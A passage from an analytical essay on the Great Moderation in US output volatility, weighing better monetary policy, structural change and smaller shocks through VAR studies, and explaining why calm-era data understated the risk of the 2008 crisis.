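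Policymakers had also abandoned good policy before. Inflation had been fairly stable from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s, and Bernanke cited research that judged monetary policy better before the late 1960s than in the 1970s. Labonte noted that any explanation based on policy has to account for good decisions in the 1960s, bad ones in the 1970s and good ones again afterwards. Taylor's *The Rules-Discretion Cycle in Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (2011) described repeated swings between rules and discretion, beginning with a turn towards discretion in the 1960s and 1970s. In a later paper, Taylor concluded that central bank independence, though crucial, had not been enough to prevent such swings. Even if officials remembered the lessons of the 1970s, as Bernanke trusted them to, they might still make a different mistake.

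Good policy can bring the economy down to the Taylor curve, but the curve's position depends partly on the size of the shocks. If supply shocks became larger, the curve would move outwards, and the economy would be more volatile even if the central bank did everything right.

The formula can also give an interest rate that a central bank cannot set. With inflation at 1 percent and output 7 percent below trend, it gives −1 percent, and central banks can't push rates far below zero because people would hold cash instead. Interest-rate policy therefore has least room to help in a severe slump with low inflation. The formula also has no term for debt or asset prices, so a central bank could follow it exactly while borrowing grew to dangerous levels.

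### The shift to services

Of the structural explanations, the shift from manufacturing to services would have been the easiest to rely on. Demand for haircuts, schooling and medical care fluctuates less than demand for cars, and rich economies seldom return to manufacturing after moving away from it. Arthur Burns was already counting on this shift in 1960 to make the economy more stable.

Like McConnell and Perez Quiros, Stock and Watson tested the idea by holding each sector's share of output constant, in their case at its 1965 level. Their results, with the volatility of four-quarter growth in percentage points, were as follows:

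| Sector | Volatility 1960–1983 | Volatility 1984–2001 | Share of output 1960 (%) | Share of output 2001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 8.4 | 5.3 | 18 | 18 |
| Nondurable goods | 3.0 | 1.8 | 31 | 19 |
| Services | 1.2 | 0.8 | 39 | 53 |
| Structures | 7.2 | 4.8 | 11 | 9 |
| GDP, actual shares | 2.7 | 1.6 | | |
| GDP, 1965 shares | 3.1 | 1.8 | | |

The shift toward services explains little of the decline in volatility, which is about 40 percent whether sector shares are held fixed or allowed to change. Services grew mostly at the expense of nondurable goods such as food and clothing, which were already fairly steady. The two most volatile sectors, durable goods and structures, kept roughly the same shares, and every sector became steadier. The shift also took four decades, while volatility fell sharply in the mid-1980s.

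Stock and Watson noted that their calculation could understate the effect, because steadier jobs in services might steady people's incomes and, in turn, their spending on houses and cars. Labonte also cited Andrew Eggers and Yannis Ioannides, who found a much larger effect when they classified output by industry instead of by type of spending. Most other studies he surveyed found that structural causes could not be the main explanation.

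### Inventories

Inventories, the goods and materials that firms hold in stock, can amplify a downturn. When sales drop unexpectedly, unsold goods pile up, and a firm that wants to clear them has to cut production by more than its sales have fallen. A firm with better information and smaller stocks notices the drop sooner and has less to clear. In the 1980s many manufacturers adopted "just-in-time" methods, in which materials arrive shortly before the factory needs them. This change matches the timing of the fall in volatility better than the shift to services does.

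The inventory explanation came from McConnell and Perez Quiros, who had found that production of durable goods became steadier while sales did not. In a 1998 paper, they added that this roughly coincided with a fall in inventories' share of durable goods output. In later work with James Kahn, they attributed two thirds of the fall in volatility to the change in inventories, according to Labonte, and argued that neither better policy nor luck should have affected inventories.

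Stock and Watson disputed the evidence that better inventory management had steadied the economy. They found that sales of durable goods had also become steadier, though apparently not until the early 1990s. More importantly, how much more production had steadied than sales depended on the period over which they measured growth. For growth from one quarter to the next, the volatility of durable goods production fell to 47 percent of its earlier level and that of sales to 79 percent. For growth over four quarters, the figures were nearly equal, at 62 and 65 percent. Better inventory management could therefore have smoothed production between neighbouring quarters, but it did little over a year or more, the horizon that matters most for recessions.

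Stock and Watson raised two further difficulties with the inventory explanation. Most manufacturing inventories are raw materials and half-finished products, which do little to smooth production. And although manufacturers had reduced these stocks relative to sales, their stocks of finished goods had grown, as had those of retailers and wholesalers. Stock and Watson also described an alternative from the economists Valerie Ramey and Daniel Vine, who suggested that slightly steadier sales could make production much steadier. If car sales vary only a little, a factory can adjust with overtime instead of adding and removing whole shifts. In that case, calmer demand would have steadied both inventories and production.

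Stock and Watson did not consider any of this decisive, but the evidence that inventories were the main cause looks weak, especially over longer horizons. If they were the main cause, the calm would last only while firms kept their stocks low and deliveries arrived on time. A factory that holds a few hours of parts copes well with small changes in demand but badly when a supplier suddenly shuts down.

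### Easier credit

The third structural explanation is financial innovation. When borrowing is easy, households do not have to cut their spending whenever their income drops, and firms can keep investing through a weak year. Blanchard and Simon had proposed this as a reason for steadier consumption and investment. Stock and Watson also cited international evidence that economic growth tends to become steadier after countries open their stock markets.

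House-building seemed the most promising place to find the effect in the United States. Stock and Watson estimated that the volatility of its four-quarter growth fell from 14.2 percentage points in 1981 to 6.0 in 1985, while commercial and industrial construction did not become steadier. In the 1970s and 1980s, lenders introduced adjustable-rate mortgages, investors began to buy bundles of mortgages, and new kinds of lenders took business from the savings institutions that had dominated the market. If qualified borrowers could now get a loan whenever they were willing to pay the going rate, demand for new houses should have fluctuated less.

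The timing is again a difficulty, because these changes took years but the volatility of house-building fell abruptly. Financial markets in general also developed gradually, over several decades. House-building could also have become steadier because the rest of the economy did, or because interest rates fluctuated less than in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Stock and Watson left this question to future research.

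If easier credit had allowed households to smooth their spending, individual households' consumption should have become steadier, but Labonte cited evidence suggesting that it had become more volatile. Total consumption can still be steady if households' ups and downs cancel out, but easier borrowing would not cause that. The evidence gives little support to the claim that financial innovation caused the calm as a whole, though it does not rule out a role for credit in housing.

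Even if financial innovation had calmed the economy, the calm would have depended on lenders continuing to lend in bad times. They can do so when only a few borrowers are in trouble. When lenders themselves are making losses, they tend to cut lending to everyone at once, and households that relied on credit instead of savings are then worse off than if they had never been able to borrow. Financial innovation could therefore make ordinary years smoother and a financial crisis more damaging.

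By 1 August 2008, when Labonte updated his survey, the economy had suffered large shocks from housing, the financial sector and energy prices. He wrote that growth had nevertheless remained positive that year, and that this could be seen as evidence that the Great Moderation was continuing. The Great Recession had already begun, and the worst of it was still to come.

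## Good luck: measuring how much of the calm came from smaller shocks

If better policy explains only a modest part of the steadier output after 1984, and structural change explains not much more, the main remaining candidate is that the shocks to the economy became smaller. This good-luck hypothesis gives forecasters the least basis for expecting the calm to last, because nobody controls the shocks and nobody could say when larger ones would return. The evidence for it comes mainly from one kind of model and one kind of experiment.

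### A model that forecasts several series at once

A vector autoregression, or VAR, extends the growth equation of the earlier studies to several series at a time. That equation forecast this quarter's growth from past growth alone. A VAR forecasts growth from the recent past of growth, inflation, interest rates and any other series in the model, and it contains a similar equation for each of those other series. Stock and Watson used GDP growth, the change in inflation, the federal funds rate and the growth of commodity prices, with four quarters of history for each:

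X(t) = Φ(1)·X(t−1) + Φ(2)·X(t−2) + Φ(3)·X(t−3) + Φ(4)·X(t−4) + u(t)

X(t) is the list of the four values in quarter t, and each Φ is a four-by-four grid of coefficients. For example, one coefficient measures how growth this quarter tends to differ when the interest rate was one point higher last quarter. The four forecast errors in u(t) are the shocks, and the Φ grids describe how those shocks propagate.

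The shocks and their propagation together determine how volatile each series is. The variance of growth is the sum of what all past shocks contribute. A researcher who estimates the model separately for two periods can therefore calculate the variance for each period. The researcher can also run counterfactual simulations, which calculate the variance that would result from combining the early shocks with the late propagation, or the late shocks with the early propagation.

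Stock and Watson compared 1960–1983 with 1984–2001. With each period's own shocks and propagation, the model gave standard deviations of four-quarter growth of 2.76 and 1.43 percentage points, close to the measured 2.71 and 1.59. The late shocks with the early propagation gave 1.48, and the early shocks with the late propagation gave 2.63. So if the shocks of the 1970s had hit the economy of the 1990s, the 1990s would have been almost as turbulent as the 1970s.

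The experiment came out differently for inflation. The standard deviation of changes in inflation fell from 1.52 to 0.57 in the model. Exchanging only the shocks lowered it to 0.95, and exchanging only the propagation lowered it to 0.92. Each change steadied inflation by about the same amount, which fits the wide agreement that policy helped to control it.

The result for output survived most changes to the model, including a longer history for each series, monthly data, and an early period that stopped in 1978. But an apparently minor change, measuring commodity prices with the producer price index for crude materials, raised the figure for the late shocks with the early propagation from 1.48 to 2.13. Smaller shocks alone then account for about 56 percent of the fall in variance, compared with 97 percent in the main version. Stock and Watson found this curious and went with the majority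 of their versions, which is reasonable, but a share that depends this much on the choice of price index is less solid than the headline figures suggest.

### Separating policy from the shocks

A VAR of this kind cannot show whether policy made the shocks look smaller, because its forecast errors combine everything that happened within the quarter. If demand drops unexpectedly and the Federal Reserve responds at once, the error in the growth equation reflects the drop after the response has softened it.

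To isolate the Federal Reserve's part, Stock and Watson built a second VAR that included some economic theory. In one equation spending depends on the real interest rate, in another inflation depends on expected output gaps, and in a third the central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule, responding to expected inflation and output. They could not estimate every coefficient from the data, so they assumed three: −0.2 for the response of spending to the real interest rate, 0.3 for the response of inflation to the output gap, and 0.5 for the weight that price-setters give to the future. They then estimated the policy rule separately for 1960–1978 and 1984–2001.

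This gives three things to exchange between the periods: the coefficients on past values, the size of the shocks, and the policy coefficients. The standard deviations of four-quarter growth, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Shocks | Policy | With early coefficients on past values | With late coefficients on past values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Early | Late | 2.41 | 2.30 |
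| Late | Early | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Late | Late | 1.50 | 1.41 |

The early economy, with all its own values, has a standard deviation of 2.54, and the late economy 1.41. Giving the early economy the late policy lowers 2.54 only to 2.41. Giving it the late shocks lowers 2.54 to 1.59. Because the contributions of different shocks add up in variances and not in standard deviations, the shares have to come from the squares:

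- Fall in variance to explain: 2.54² − 1.41² = 6.45 − 1.99 = 4.46
- Fall from the change in policy alone: 2.54² − 2.41² = 6.45 − 5.81 = 0.64
- Share of policy: 0.64 / 4.46 = 14 percent

The same calculation for the shocks gives 3.92 / 4.46, or 88 percent. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because a policy that dampens shocks removes more variance when the shocks are large.

For the same reason, policy's share of the fall depends on where in the table one swaps the early policy for the late one. If the shocks have already become smaller, changing the policy in the early economy (from 1.59 to 1.50) accounts for only 6 percent of the fall. In the economy with all the late values except policy, the change from 1.67 to 1.41 accounts for 18 percent, a figure that Stock and Watson also report. If the early shocks had hit an economy with the late coefficients on past values, the better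 policy would have lowered the standard deviation from 2.68 to 2.30, or 42 percent of the total fall. The shocks' share, calculated in the same four ways, never drops below 74 percent. Within this model, there is little doubt that smaller shocks account for most of the fall, but the size of policy's contribution is much less certain.

The calculation may also understate policy's role in the calm. It changes the policy coefficients but keeps the coefficients on past values fixed. Those would probably change too if the central bank behaved differently, because they partly reflect how people respond to it. Jean Boivin, an economist at the conference where the paper was presented, worried that the spending equation did not control enough for what people expected of monetary policy.

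### How the answer moves with the assumptions

Economists disagreed about all three assumed coefficients. Small theoretical models sometimes set the response of spending to interest rates at −1, while traditional estimates often put it at −0.1 or closer to zero. In some models price-setters ignored the future, while in many others they gave it full weight.

Stock and Watson repeated the calculation for twelve combinations of the three values. If spending does not react to interest rates within the quarter, policy accounts for 6 percent of the fall in variance. If spending's response is −0.5, policy's share is 36 percent. If price-setters give the future a weight of 0.9, policy's share is 67 percent.

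Stock and Watson concluded that the share was between 10 and 25 percent for most combinations, and that very large shares came with implausible policy rules, in which the Federal Reserve raised the real interest rate by four points or more for each extra point of inflation. The results only partly support this. Five of the twelve shares are in that range, five are higher and two are lower. The 67 percent share can be ruled out because it depends on an implausible rule, but one combination gives 57 percent and three give 36 or 37 percent with real responses of 1.6 to 2.1 points. Those responses are still strong, since they mean raising the nominal rate by 2.6 to 3.1 points for each point of inflation, about twice the 1.5 in Taylor's formula. A reader who finds them hard to believe has some reason to side with Stock and Watson, but the 10 to 25 percent range depends on their judgement of which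 assumptions are sensible, not on the data alone.

### Which shocks became smaller

If the shocks became smaller, one would like to know which ones. Stock and Watson took several series that other economists had constructed to represent particular kinds of shock, compared their standard deviations before and after the start of 1984, and calculated how much of the fall in the variance of GDP growth each change could explain:

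| Shock | Standard deviation after 1984, relative to before | Share of the fall in variance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy, early period to 1983 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Monetary policy, early period to 1978 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0.83 | 2 |
| Government spending | 0.94 | 3 |
| Productivity | 0.75 | 15 |
| Oil price | 2.80 | −12 |
| Oil price, counting only rises above the past year's peak | 1.09 | 5 |
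| All commodity prices | 0.73 | 18 |

Oil price rises are the best-known shocks of the 1970s, but the price of oil fluctuated almost three times as much after 1984 as before, so oil alone should have made growth less steady. Smaller monetary policy shocks, meaning smaller departures of the interest rate from the Federal Reserve's usual rule, account for some of the calm only if the early period includes the exceptionally volatile years from 1979 to 1983.

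The shares cannot simply be added up, because the shock series are correlated with each other and some of the same events appear in more than one row. Stock and Watson judged that all the shocks together left perhaps three quarters of the fall in volatility unexplained.

Stock and Watson's overall split in the published chapter was 10 to 25 percent for better policy, 20 to 30 percent for "identifiable good luck" (smaller productivity and commodity price shocks), and 40 to 60 percent for "other, unknown forms of good luck". The abstract of their 2002 working paper has the same two figures for luck but a higher one for policy, 20 to 30 percent. The difference is small compared with the range across the twelve combinations, but it is a good reason to treat any single percentage from this literature as approximate.

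The largest share of the decline in volatility, attributed to unknown forms of luck, deserves the most suspicion. In the chapter, these "manifest themselves as smaller reduced-form forecast errors", and the smaller errors are the only evidence for them. The model's forecasts of growth became more accurate after 1984, and the researchers could not find out why. They concluded that much of the decline, perhaps half, was unaccounted for.

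Calling this remainder luck implies that its cause came from outside the economy, not from anything policymakers or firms did, and that it might go away. The errors are not evidence for either claim. Smaller errors could equally come from a lasting change that four variables are too few to capture. They could even come from better statistics, as Kenneth Rogoff, then at the International Monetary Fund, suggested at the conference after noting that stock prices had not become any steadier. Stock replied that measurement problems were more likely in the stock market figures because accounting rules had changed. The warning that the quiet years might be a hiatus depends on calling the remainder luck. If it is simply unexplained, a forecaster has no more reason to expect the calm to end than to expect it to last.

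### Other studies that pointed to luck

Robert Hall, commenting on the chapter, argued that the method itself made it hard to find any role for propagation. Suppose that the level of output is close to a random walk, which means that shocks to it hardly fade, and let ρ be the share of its level that carries over to the next year. With ρ just below 1, a little fading sets in. The variance of the change in output over k years then depends on ρ at the rate

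k(k − 2)/2 × (variance of the shocks)

For an AR(1) process with coefficient ρ and a shock variance of 1, the derivative of the variance of k-year changes with respect to ρ, evaluated at ρ = 1, is −0.5 for k = 1, zero for k = 2 and 40 for k = 10. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.99, the variance of one-year changes rises by only half a percent, but the variance of ten-year changes falls by about 4 percent. Anyone who looks only at one-year changes, as Stock and Watson did, will almost automatically find that persistence did not matter.

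Mark Watson replied that another team had found that fluctuations of every length had become smaller. Ahmed, Levin and Wilson (2004), in *Recent U.S. Macroeconomic Stability*, compared the explanations by separating a data series into slow and fast movements. Better inventory management should mostly reduce quick movements from quarter to quarter, better monetary policy should mostly reduce swings that last several years, and smaller shocks should reduce all movements in about the same proportion. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that smaller shocks accounted for much of the decline in output volatility and that good luck was the most likely explanation. For consumer price inflation, they gave policy and business practices a larger role. They also used VARs, and an earlier version of the study gave some weight to changes in how shocks spread through the economy, apparently because they measured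 commodity prices with the index for crude materials.

Other researchers allowed the policy rule and the shocks to change at any time, instead of splitting the data at one date. Sims and Zha (2006), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, compared models in which the economy could switch back and forth between regimes. In the version that fitted best, only the size of the shocks changed. When they let the policy rule change too, the differences between regimes were too small to account for the rise and fall of inflation. Justiniano and Primiceri (2008), in *The Time-Varying Volatility of Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, used a much more detailed theoretical model of the economy and traced most of the decline in volatility to smaller shocks to investment. In such a model, a shock to investment is the movement that the investment equation cannot explain, so easier access to finance,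 rather than luck, could be one reason these shocks shrank.

Gambetti, Pappa and Canova (2005), in *The structural dynamics of US output and inflation*, let every coefficient drift over time and identified shocks by the direction in which each kind should move the economy in theory. They attributed the steadier output to technology shocks contributing less to its variation. This was partly luck, because the shocks had become smaller, and partly structural change, because they also spread through the economy differently. However, the margins of error were so large that the changes in volatility and persistence over time were not statistically significant. With only one country's postwar data, a model that lets everything change may be too imprecise to show much about what actually changed.

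In August 2003, Stock and Watson presented their follow-up paper at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They had found that the old policy would have left output about as steady. The commentator, DeLong, was rethinking the policy-centred history he taught. In that history, which he associated above all with Christina Romer, the founding of the Federal Reserve made it possible to avoid liquidity crises like those of 1873, the 1890s and 1907. His reaction is not evidence about what caused the calm, but he had a stake in the policy explanation, so it suggests how strong the case for luck looked at the time. It is less clear that the paper bore on his whole history, because Stock and Watson had studied the size of ordinary fluctuations since 1960, and much of DeLong's history was about financial panics.

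### How better policy can pass for smaller shocks

Six months later, Bernanke replied that policy can affect the shocks a model measures, and he described four ways this could happen.

Better policy can change behaviour that is held fixed in the model. High and erratic inflation distorts decisions about spending, investment and inventories, so an economy with steady inflation may absorb the same events more easily. In a study that treats the economy's structure as independent of policy, this improvement will show up as structural change or luck.

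Policy can also cause events that later look like outside shocks. Bernanke cited research by Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian, who argued that the large oil price rises of the 1970s were possible mainly because monetary policy had been too loose beforehand. If he was right, more than the unexplained half of Stock and Watson's split is in doubt. Part of the 20 to 30 percent they could identify came from calmer commodity prices, which may have resulted from better policy.

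A third possibility is that policy changes how strongly outside events affect the economy. When firms and households expect low inflation, firms pass less of an oil price increase on to their customers, so the same increase shows up as a smaller shock to output and consumer prices. This would help explain why oil prices fluctuated much more after 1984 without making growth less steady.

Expectations of inflation can rise for no visible reason, which the economist Marvin Goodfriend called an "inflation scare". In a model's estimates, a scare looks like an adverse supply shock. A central bank that follows the Taylor principle makes scares rarer, but economists using the model would attribute the resulting calm to good luck instead of better policy.

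The timing of this last channel is doubtful. Stock and Watson had noted at Jackson Hole that there was no sign of firmly anchored inflation expectations in the United States until recently. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2003), a participant who drew on OECD research accepted this for the United States but called the argument a little "Americo-centrique", since most other OECD countries had shown early signs of anchoring. That helps the policy explanation abroad but leaves it weakest in the United States, where the drop in volatility was best documented. In 2004, twenty years after the drop, Bernanke himself cited evidence that American expectations were still not as well anchored as he would have liked.

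A VAR can make calm that came from better policy look like luck. Suppose the outside events hitting an economy have a standard deviation of 1 throughout, and in the early period they move output one for one. Then the central bank becomes more reliable, people react less nervously, and the same events move output only 0.6 as much. The forecast errors from a VAR will have a standard deviation of 1 in the early period and 0.6 in the late one. Simulating the early economy with the late errors makes it calm, and simulating the late economy with the early errors makes it turbulent. A researcher would conclude that luck explains all of the calm, even though the outside events were the same size in both periods.

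Benati and Surico (2009), in *VAR Analysis and the Great Moderation*, tested the method on artificial data for which the right answer was known. They generated the data from a standard theoretical model in which only the central bank's policy changed, from violating the Taylor principle to satisfying it, while the variance of the underlying shocks stayed the same. When they analysed these data as other researchers had analysed the American figures, they found a significant drop in the size of the VAR's errors, and the counterfactual simulations wrongly pointed to good luck.

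This undermines the inference from the counterfactuals to luck, but it does not establish that policy caused the real calm. The test shows only what the method would report if policy were the cause, and the method would report much the same if luck were the cause. The artificial economy was also built so that policy has powerful effects. Still, the finding weakens all the VAR studies because they share the method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

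### Larger models, hidden quantities and lags

A small model can also exaggerate the shocks because it lacks information. If firms' order books predict growth and the model leaves them out, it counts changes that an informed forecaster would have seen coming as shocks. Giannone, Lenza and Reichlin (2008), in *Explaining the Great Moderation: It Is Not the Shocks*, ran the counterfactual exercise with VARs of different sizes. With few variables, smaller shocks explained the calm, as in earlier work. As they added variables, the role of the shocks shrank, and in the larger models a change in propagation explained the decline in volatility. Stock and Watson had found similar results when they replaced commodity prices with a single index summarising their 168 series, but one index may not add enough information to settle the matter. If Giannone and colleagues are right, the calm came from a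 change in how the economy worked. That sounds more durable than luck, but inferring that the calm would last would still require explaining what had changed and why the change would persist.

Jordi Galí, who discussed Stock and Watson's paper alongside Hall, raised a different problem. Stabilisation policy can affect the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output, but it has little influence on potential output. The share of the calm that policy could have caused therefore depends on how much of the decline in volatility came from the gap, which is hard to determine because nobody can observe potential output. Using estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the United States Congress, Galí found that the standard deviation of quarterly changes in the gap fell from 1.06 to 0.54 percentage points, while that of growth in potential output fell from 0.48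 to 0.28. On these estimates, most of the decline was in the part that policy can affect. When he applied a definition from a theoretical model of sticky prices and wages to the same GDP figures, the standard deviation fell from 0.86 to 0.53 for the gap and from 1.18 to 0.68 for potential output, so smaller non-policy shocks could explain more of the calm.

Galí also raised a problem for the view that better policy brought the calm. Many economists believe monetary policy affects output only after a delay. If so, better policy should change how shocks propagate in later quarters, and it is hard to see why it would shrink the errors in the current quarter, where nearly all of the change appeared. He thought a model with realistic delays, which Stock and Watson's lacked, might resolve this. Bernanke's point about expectations offers another possible explanation, because people can react at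 once to what they expect the central bank to do.

Mark Gertler, one of the volume's editors, noted that the early period had several deep recessions and the later one very few. If economies contract more sharply than they expand, a model that treats both alike may record a deep recession as a run of large shocks. He thought Volcker's campaign against inflation, rather than bad shocks, could plausibly have caused the 1980–82 recession.

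Two papers co-written by Luca Gambetti disagreed about which shocks had become less important. A 2005 draft by Gambetti and colleagues credited the decline in volatility to technology shocks, whereas *On the Sources of the Great Moderation* (Galí and Gambetti, 2009) found that the contribution of other shocks had shrunk. The 2009 paper also found that hours worked had become more volatile relative to output and that productivity responded differently to shocks. Smaller shocks of every kind would not have changed these relationships, so Galí and Gambetti favoured a more complicated explanation than luck.

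### What the evidence allowed a forecaster to say by 2007

Most of the work that undermined the VAR evidence appeared in 2008 and 2009, after the Great Recession had begun. At the end of 2007, forecasters had several studies that favoured the luck explanation and Bernanke's reasons for doubting them, but no agreed way to decide between the two.

Stock and Watson's estimates can be used to calculate what would happen if the shocks returned to their old size. In their table, growth over four quarters has a standard deviation of 2.54 in the early economy and 1.41 in the calm years. Combining the late economy and policy with the early shocks gives 2.30, so changes in policy and structure would have preserved about a quarter of the fall in variance. If four-quarter growth averages 3 percent and is normally distributed, the chance that output shrinks over a given four quarters is about 12 percent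 in the early economy, 2 percent in the calm years, and 10 percent if the old shocks return. On this estimate, most of the protection against ordinary recessions depended on the shocks staying small.

If Bernanke was right, most of that protection would last as long as good policy did. The studies did not establish how likely each view was to be right, so suppose a forecaster gave them even odds and generously assumed that calm based on policy would certainly last ten years. Under the luck view, the chance of losing the calm in any quarter was unknown. McConnell and Perez Quiros's estimate implies about 1 percent, and the record up to 2007 could not rule out 3 percent. The overall chance that the calm would end within ten years is then between about 17 and 35 percent. These figures are consistent with Blanchard and Simon's judgment that a major reversal was unlikely, but they are too high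 to justify planning as if the calm were certain to last.

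## Why smaller ordinary fluctuations did not show that disasters were rarer

A forecaster who knew for certain in 2007 that volatility would stay low would have known something useful about typical quarters. But the third premise is about tail risk, which can differ greatly between two series with the same volatility.

In the speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared British share prices in the ten years before the financial crisis with about three centuries of records. The standard deviation of monthly changes was 4.1 percent in both. Kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values and is 0 for a normal curve, was 3.8 in the recent decade and 62.3 over the full record. Government bond yields also had almost identical standard deviations in the two periods, but their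 kurtosis was 3.1 in the recent decade and 32.2 over the full record. The decade's stock market volatility was average, but the decade happened to contain nothing like the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

### What 96 quiet quarters could show

The crisis rate is the probability that a severe crisis begins in a given quarter. Danielsson's *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* cites a database in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis once every 43 years. A reasonable starting point is therefore one crisis every 40 years, or a crisis rate of 1 in 160 per quarter.

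If the rate is p in every quarter, the chance of n quarters in a row without a crisis is (1 − p)ⁿ. There were 96 quarters from the start of 1984 to the end of 2007, and (159/160)⁹⁶ is about 0.55. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Average time between crises | Chance of no crisis in 96 quarters (%) | Chance of at least one in the next ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 30 | 40 |
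| 40 years | 55 | 22 |
| 80 years | 74 | 12 |
| 160 years | 86 | 6 |

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that crises still come once in 40 years or that the rate has halved to once in 80. The 24 years without a crisis were more probable under the lower rate, but only by a factor of 0.74/0.55, or about 1.35. This should raise the person's probability for the lower rate from 50 to 57 percent. The estimated chance of a crisis in the next ten years would fall from 17.0 to 16.2 percent, which would hardly change anyone's plans. It would take about 240 years without a crisis for the evidence to favour the lower rate by a factor of 20.

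The same 96 quarters are strong evidence that growth became less volatile. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a table of the official growth figures, gives each quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is how much output would change in a year at that pace. The standard deviation of these figures was 4.5 percentage points from mid-1954 to the end of 1983 and 2.08 from 1984 to 2007. If growth is normally distributed and the quarters are independent, the later figures are about 4 quadrillion times more probable if the standard deviation halved than if it stayed the same. Quarters are not fully independent, but even if only one in four counted as separate evidence, the factor would be about 8,000.

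The two factors are so different because every growth figure is evidence of how widely growth varies, while a quarter without a crisis provides almost no evidence about the crisis rate. The probability of such a quarter was 99.4 percent under one hypothesis and 99.7 percent under the other.

A defender of the third premise could answer that the calm years included financial shocks, such as the 1987 crash in share prices and the collapse of LTCM, a large hedge fund, in 1998. Readers pointed to such episodes in replies to Potter's (2011) Federal Reserve Bank of New York post, *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*. He answered that there had been big financial shocks, but that their effects were not visible in data on real activity. If the economy kept withstanding shocks that would once have caused a recession, that is better evidence of resilience than calm quarters are.

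Surviving these shocks is still weak evidence that disasters had become rarer, because there were only a few of them, and an economy that survives a crash may be robust or may have narrowly escaped disaster. The calculation also assumes that the crisis rate stays the same however long the calm lasts. If calm itself makes a crisis more likely, the quiet record is even weaker evidence.

### The last quarter of 2008

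In the last quarter of 2008, output fell at an annual rate of 8.5 percent, which was 11.75 points below the average growth of 3.25 percent from 1984 to 2007. That gap was 5.6 times the calm years' standard deviation of 2.08 points.

On a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, a quarter as bad as the one in 2008 should occur about once in 25 million years. Yet output had fallen faster in the first quarter of 1958, at an annual rate of 10.0 percent, and it fell at a rate of 8.0 percent in the second quarter of 1980. A normal curve fitted to the figures from mid-1954 to 1983 puts the 2008 quarter 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which should happen about once in 65 years.

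Measurement error in the calm years does not explain the misleading answer. With 96 quarters of data, the standard deviation is known to within about 0.3 points either way. Even if it were 2.38 rather than 2.08, the event would still be expected only once in several hundred thousand years.

The mistake was to assume that quarterly growth followed a normal curve. The many ordinary quarters near the middle largely determine the curve's two parameters, its mean and standard deviation. The probability of an extreme quarter then comes from the formula, not from observed extremes. Under that formula, growth should be more than two standard deviations below the mean in one quarter in 44, more than three in one in about 740, and more than four in one in about 32,000. Even the calm sample contained a small sign that this assumption was wrong. Its worst quarter, the last of 1990, was 3.3 standard deviations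 below the mean, which should happen only about once in 500 years under a normal curve.

A hypothetical economy shows how a calm sample can hide the risk of a severe fall in output. Suppose that one quarter in 160, on average, is a crisis quarter, in which growth has a mean of −5 percent and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that growth in every other quarter follows the normal curve of the calm years. A fall of 8.5 percent or worse then occurs about once in 210 years, instead of once in 25 million under the normal curve alone. But there is a 55 percent chance that 96 quarters of data from this economy would contain no crisis quarter, and a researcher would then find nothing wrong with the normal curve.

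Real crises may well come from a separate process of this kind. A normal curve suits outcomes that are the sum of many small, independent influences, but in a crisis the influences stop being independent. Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, argues that banks pursue profit on about 999 days in a thousand and survival on the other one, when they all hoard cash, sell assets and refuse loans at once. He concludes that models fitted to the normal days cannot be used to forecast how likely a crisis is or what would happen in one.

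Some people inside banks treated the normal curve as though it held on days of extreme market moves. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer told the *Financial Times* that the firm was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane calculated that under a normal distribution, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe, and he concluded that the model was wrong.

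### Forecasts and stress tests fitted to calm years

Professional forecasters made a milder version of the same mistake. In October 2007, New York Fed staff forecast that the economy would grow by 2.6 percent during 2008. Potter judged this forecast against forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, almost exactly the calm years. Those errors implied about a 70 percent chance that growth would fall between 1.3 and 3.9 percent. He put actual growth at −3.3 percent. Current official figures average about −2.5 percent over the four quarters, which still makes the error about four times the 1.3-point margin.

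The staff did estimate the chance of a recession, but mostly of the mild kind they had come to expect. Until the autumn of 2008, they put the probability of a recession as deep as the real one at no more than 15 percent. The Harvard economist Robert Barro saw these calculations and pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in countries that went on to have depressions. Taking that into account raised the probability to about one half. Barro drew on disasters in other countries, evidence that the American record after 1984 could not provide.

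Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, measured how much the choice of years affected a model's forecasts. They took a fairly standard model of the kind central banks use and, with data up to the end of 2007, used it to forecast growth, inflation and the federal funds rate for 2008 and 2009. They estimated one version entirely from data after 1984. In the other, they kept the same estimates of how the economy responds to shocks but estimated the size of the shocks from data going back to 1954.

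Both versions gave similar central forecasts, far from what happened, but the ranges around those forecasts differed. With shocks from the calm years, actual growth lay outside the 95 percent range for about a year, and the trough was far below it. With shocks from the longer period, growth during the Great Recession stayed just inside the range. The model still did not predict the recession with the longer data, but the recession appeared unlikely rather than virtually impossible. That difference would have mattered to someone deciding how much capital a bank should hold.

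A forecaster who used the longer data would have looked badly calibrated for 24 years. A normal curve fitted to output growth from mid-1954 to 1983 has a 95 percent range from about −5 to 12.5 percent. About five of the next 96 quarters should have fallen outside it, and none did. A colleague who had switched to the calm figures would have had the better record every year until 2008. A single standard deviation cannot serve both to describe ordinary quarters and to judge the risk of a disaster. The longer record can also understate that risk. In the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, output fell at an annual rate of 28 percent, about seven standard deviations below the mean even by the 1954–1983 figures.

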